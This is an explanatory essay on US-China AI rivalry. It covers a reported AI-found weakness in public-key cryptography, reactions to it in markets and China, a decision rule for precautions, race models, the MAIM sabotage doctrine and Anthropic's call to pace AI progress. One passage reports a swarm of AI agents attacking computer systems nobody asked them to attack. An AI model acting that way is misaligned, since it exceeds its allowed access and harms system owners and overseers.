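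The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so it could not independently confirm where the discovery came from. But the claim was mathematical, and a competent mathematician who has the method can check it without trusting whoever supplied it. Whitehouse's word "valid" is therefore stronger evidence than an ally's agreement about a defector would be. It would be stronger still if he had said that British mathematicians had reproduced the result.

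Britain's timetable is also evidence of how serious its experts thought the discovery was. The NCSC kept its target of completing the most important changes by 1 January 2031, which it would presumably have changed if it had expected criminals to be emptying bank accounts by spring. CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat* reports that Whitehouse called the timetable sufficient to manage the risk, though he wanted organisations that could move faster to do so.

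#### What the press and markets added

Reporters and executives supplied the missing details. The headline of Tangermann (2026), *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, went further than the NSA's warning, though the article noted that no company had announced such a breakthrough. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet security company Cloudflare and said AI companies had briefed him, told people to "assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography" was affected. These are two widely used systems for protecting data (Gongora, *Digital security*).

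The Financial Times reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Both this report and Prince's account could be right, because a new method might make RSA easier to attack without making keys of that length breakable. Prince was also giving advice about what to assume rather than reporting a result.

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) relayed a New York Times report that the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The companies did not confirm the request, but wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which suggests they disagreed with suspending it.

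Investors had already reacted. Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic curves, fell about 18%, from above $59,000 on Wednesday 2 December to $48,260 on Friday afternoon, according to ETV Bharat's *Why A Cybersecurity Scare Sent Bitcoin And Other Cryptocurrencies Down Sharply?* (2026). allAfrica's *Bitcoin Slides Toward $50,000 As Encryption Fears Drive Investors* (2026) reports that shares in the security companies Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Zscaler rose about 14% on the Thursday, and that the cryptocurrency Zcash, which had been promoting its work on post-quantum protection, rose about 30%. These gains suggest that fear about encryption helped cause Bitcoin's fall.

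But bitcoin was already weak before the warning, down from about $97,000 earlier in the year. Mint's *AI breakthrough rattles Bitcoin* (2026) adds that investors withdrew $6.2 billion from American bitcoin funds in November and that rising bond yields were putting pressure on the price. Nobody can work out from the price which algorithm has a flaw, because the people selling didn't know.

A partial disclosure is hard to get right. ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites Axios's view that governments and companies have to warn the public without causing panic or helping attackers. The announcements of 2 December urged people to hurry without explaining what was wrong, and the companies issued a fuller statement only after three days of guessing.

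### What a foreign government could conclude

A Chinese official reading the statement could be fairly sure that the weaknesses exist, because two rival companies reported them separately and two governments vouched for them. The companies gain from a reputation for powerful models, but American agencies would have little reason to rewrite their guidance to help that reputation.

He could also make a good guess about the kind of algorithm. Post-quantum standards mainly replace methods for agreeing on a secret key and signing messages, such as RSA and elliptic curves. Switching to them would do little for a flaw in AES, which scrambles the data itself. The advice to switch therefore suggests, like Prince's remark, that the flaw is in a key-agreement or signing method.

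The statement was also direct evidence that American laboratories had unreleased models able to find flaws that generations of cryptographers had missed. Chinese industry speakers had suspected for some time that American firms had better systems than they showed. They now had an example, but it covered only one skill and was little evidence of how far ahead those models were in others.

He could not work out how much an attack would cost, or whether anybody had carried one out. He also could not tell how long Washington had known, because the companies gave no exact dates. Given their statement, American intelligence might have been reading Chinese messages for months, or it might have had a theorem that no existing machine could use. The statement also did not show that the companies were working for the NSA. They had reported a flaw to their government, as a company in China would have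 had to do.

State media in China drew a more general lesson. Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security* argued that if only a few foreign models can find such flaws, foreigners in effect set the timing of China's defence, and it called for top-tier domestic models. It quoted Chen Libo, an engineer at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had said at an industry event in Shanghai that there were cracks in the wall but it would not break soon. The article also stated that no widely used algorithm had been broken. The companies had not said how serious the weaknesses were, so this claim went beyond the evidence in the opposite direction from Tangermann's headline.

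The official could speed up China's own move to post-quantum algorithms without settling any of this first. That would protect China against most of the possibilities and threaten nobody.

### When to act on an uncertain claim

A simple rule covers a precaution that costs the same whether or not the claim is true. Let *p* be the probability of the claim, *L* the loss that the precaution would avoid if the claim is true, and *C* the cost of the precaution. It is worth taking when

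*p* × *L* > *C*

A precaution that costs 1 and avoids a loss of 20 is worth taking when *p* is above 1/20, or 5%. (The threshold for alarm was slightly lower, at 1 in 21, because the cost there applied only to false alarms.) Just after the leak, the smelter claim had a probability of 11%, which gives the precaution an expected benefit of 2.2 for a cost of 1.

Checking first is often better. Suppose the official could get the smelter's electricity bills for 0.1, and that they would settle the question. She would then take the precaution only in the 11% of cases where the site exists, for an expected net gain of 0.11 × 19 − 0.1, or about 2.0, compared with 1.2 from acting at once. But if half of the loss happened while she waited for the bills, the gain from checking would fall to about 0.9, and she should act at once.

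#### How a rival's reaction changes the answer

The rule treats the rival as part of the weather. Governments react to one another, and a precaution against a programme that doesn't exist may cause somebody to start it. Suppose the precaution is a large American crash programme, and that if China has no hidden programme there is a 10% chance that the American one will provoke it into starting one, with the same loss of 20. The official should now act only when

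20*p* > 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.1 × 20

The threshold rises from 5% to about 14%, so the smelter claim no longer meets it, even at 11%. If the chance of provoking China is 25%, the threshold is 24%. An official who leaves out China's reaction will think she is being prudent while making the danger more likely.

How strongly a rival reacts depends on how the precaution looks from its side. Better locks on American laboratories or new encryption can hardly frighten Beijing, but a secret military project to reach AGI first would. At 11%, the official should therefore prefer the locks, even if the project would avoid a somewhat larger loss. However, if a harmless precaution is kept secret, a rival that hears only rumours of it may mistake it for something worse.

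### Two models of a race

Reactions also affect how carefully laboratories work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford, modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013 report, journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI. Each has a random ability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster.

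The teams also differ in how much they mind losing, which the model represents as enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins as long as the AI is safe, and at 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by a gap of *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can let it win, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to that team. Or it can cut its own safety to just under *s* − *Δ* and overtake, which is worth about *s* − *Δ*. It holds back as long as the first is at least as large, which means that the leader can safely go up to

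*s* = *Δ* / *e*

or full safety if that figure is above 1. A big lead allows caution and hostility reduces it. With *e* at 0.8 and a gap of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5. If a false report convinced both teams that the gap was only 0.2, the leader would choose 0.25, and the chance of disaster would rise from 50% to 75%, although nobody's ability had changed.

Armstrong and his colleagues were surprised to find that information makes the race more dangerous on average. The table shows the results of their equations for two teams with maximum enmity.

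| Importance of ability (*μ*) | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | Chance if everybody knows every team's |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 42% |

Teams that know nothing choose a moderate level of safety, because cutting it further might gain them nothing. Teams that know they are close will cut it almost to zero. However, when teams know their own ability, it can be safer for them to know the others' abilities too if enmity is low and ability matters little.

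The result relies on the strong assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager relaxed it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, published online in 2023. In their model, a small lead improves a state's chance of winning but does not guarantee it. They found that knowing a rival's progress raises the danger if the states discover that they are close, because each then has most to gain by cutting corners. It lowers the danger if one discovers that it is far ahead or far behind, because the leader has less need to take risks and the other state has less to gain from them. Whether information is harmful overall depends mainly on how decisive a small lead is, so the earlier result does not always hold.

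For an official, therefore, the content of a disclosure matters as well as its accuracy. If good evidence shows that China is seven months behind, publishing it may let American laboratories be more careful. A rumour that the gap has closed does the most harm, and reporters prefer it because it is more exciting.

Both models simplify by assuming that teams choose their level of safety once and know exactly how much risk they are taking, while real laboratories disagree about the risk and learn as they go. Neither model accounts for the fact that some safety work also makes products better. The models are best at showing which way a belief pushes people, and their percentages should not be used as forecasts.

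### Deterrence by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more forceful response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). They argued that no great power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage through AI if it could prevent this. A state that tried could expect sabotage, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and escalating to physical attacks on data centres if necessary. The threat of sabotage would deter states from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

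"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper published in March 2025, argues that the threat of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate AI, because data centres are large, fragile and easy to find. To make this deterrence more stable, the paper recommends that governments tell each other what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and accept some inspection. It also opposes an American Manhattan Project for AI, arguing that China would see it coming and respond. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended such a project four months earlier.

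The proposal depends on correct detection. Suppose a state watches 1,000 suspicious sites, of which 20 contain a forbidden programme, and its analysts flag 90% of the sites that have one and 5% of those that don't. They will flag 18 sites with a programme and 49 without one, so nearly three out of four attacks on flagged sites would hit the wrong target. Suppose also that an attack does 10 units of harm through retaliation and lost trust, while stopping a real programme prevents 20. Under the decision rule, the state should be at least 50% sure before it attacks, but these analysts are right about only 27% of the sites they flag.

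In 1977 some American analysts were convinced that Semipalatinsk housed a Soviet beam weapon. Under a policy of preventive sabotage, the United States might have attacked what was actually a site for testing rocket engines. The unsupported claim that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s came from Wang himself.

False alarms also weaken deterrence even when no attack follows. A state gives up a programme only if doing so makes it safer. If a state would face a 60% chance of sabotage with a secret programme and 30% without one, stopping halves the risk, but the state is still likely to feel punished for something it isn't doing. Since large sites are the easiest to attack, the threat also encourages states to split up their programmes and hide them better, which makes future detection harder.

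Three analysts at the research organisation RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised related objections soon after the proposal appeared. They doubted that states could see a rival's progress clearly enough or reliably destroy a dispersed project, and feared that preventive attacks would start the war they were meant to avoid. In an article for AI Frontiers that August, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that outsiders can see chips and buildings but not a better algorithm, and that a programme might move from harmless to decisive faster than spies could report it.

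Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that deterrence does not need perfect monitoring or exact red lines, since nuclear deterrence has worked without either for decades. This is a fair point about threats to retaliate, because the victim of a nuclear strike knows it has been attacked. Under MAIM, a state would have to strike before any attack, based on an estimate. MAIM is most plausible against an enormous training run that both sides can see, and weakest against a secret programme.

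### Slowing down when a rival may be hiding something

Fear of a hidden programme also affects how companies and governments handle the dangers of their own AI. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and he feared that a more capable swarm could do the same on a catastrophic scale within six to 12 months.

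Amodei proposed three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each leading company, with access like that of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify it. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time over safety, without stopping training.

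But the second step has a limit, which Qian quotes from the essay. Democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, "chiefly the Chinese Communist Party". If they slow down more, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants the largest possible lead.

In his later essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also wanted Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one.

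If all of Anthropic's rivals had also delayed by six weeks while China carried on at full speed, the delay would have used up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If a secret Chinese model had already cut the lead to two months, as an official might fear, the same delay would use up about 70% of it. She might even think the secret model could be level with the American ones, in which case there would be no lead left.

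Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a hidden model matches the American level, and otherwise believes the American lead is seven months. Her average estimate of the lead is then 6.3 months, which leaves room for a slowdown. If she plans only for the worst case, she assumes the lead is zero and can never slow down, however unlikely a hidden model becomes. No test of public models could change her mind, because the model she fears is not public.

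In Washington, several people told Qian that America should first widen its lead so that it would feel more comfortable about slowing down. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. An official who wants to avoid such an open-ended goal could name a number in advance, such as a six-month lead on agreed tests, with a fixed allowance for what those tests might miss. The official would then need new evidence to raise the allowance.

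#### Whether a slowdown would lose the lead

Amodei's limit also assumes that China would keep advancing at the same speed. ChinaTalk disputes this, because Chinese laboratories would be about twice as far behind if they could not follow American ones closely. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would get new models to learn from about six months later, and the gap might hardly change. Restrictions on compute or automated research would reduce America's lead, but probably not eliminate it.

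As a rough calculation, suppose America is seven months ahead and works at half speed for a year, making six months of progress. If China continues at full speed, it makes 12 months of progress and the lead shrinks to one month. If half of China's progress depends on following America, China slows to three-quarters speed and makes nine months of progress, so the lead shrinks only to four months. A hidden programme with its own methods would not slow down this way, but it would also have lacked the help that has kept other Chinese laboratories close.

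Parrack (2026) argues instead, in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that compute will matter more as AI systems do more of the research themselves. America could therefore accept losing some months of its lead. Parrack also considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute and American companies could not. If one Chinese project had all of China's compute and America's was split equally among five companies, each American company would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. But pooling on that scale would take a very large state programme, and the bigger it was, the harder it would be to hide.

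Others object to Amodei's call for a slowdown. Kumari's *US-China AI rivalry puts global AI governance at a crossroads* (2026) reports that President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks America must not lose its lead. Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, wants a ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Amodei still considers a full stop neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build such AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

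Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants. The same question applies to the rule for precautions. A large lead gives American companies time to be careful, but it also gives Chinese leaders a reason to fear what those companies have not released, and the leaders' best protection might be a hidden programme of their own.
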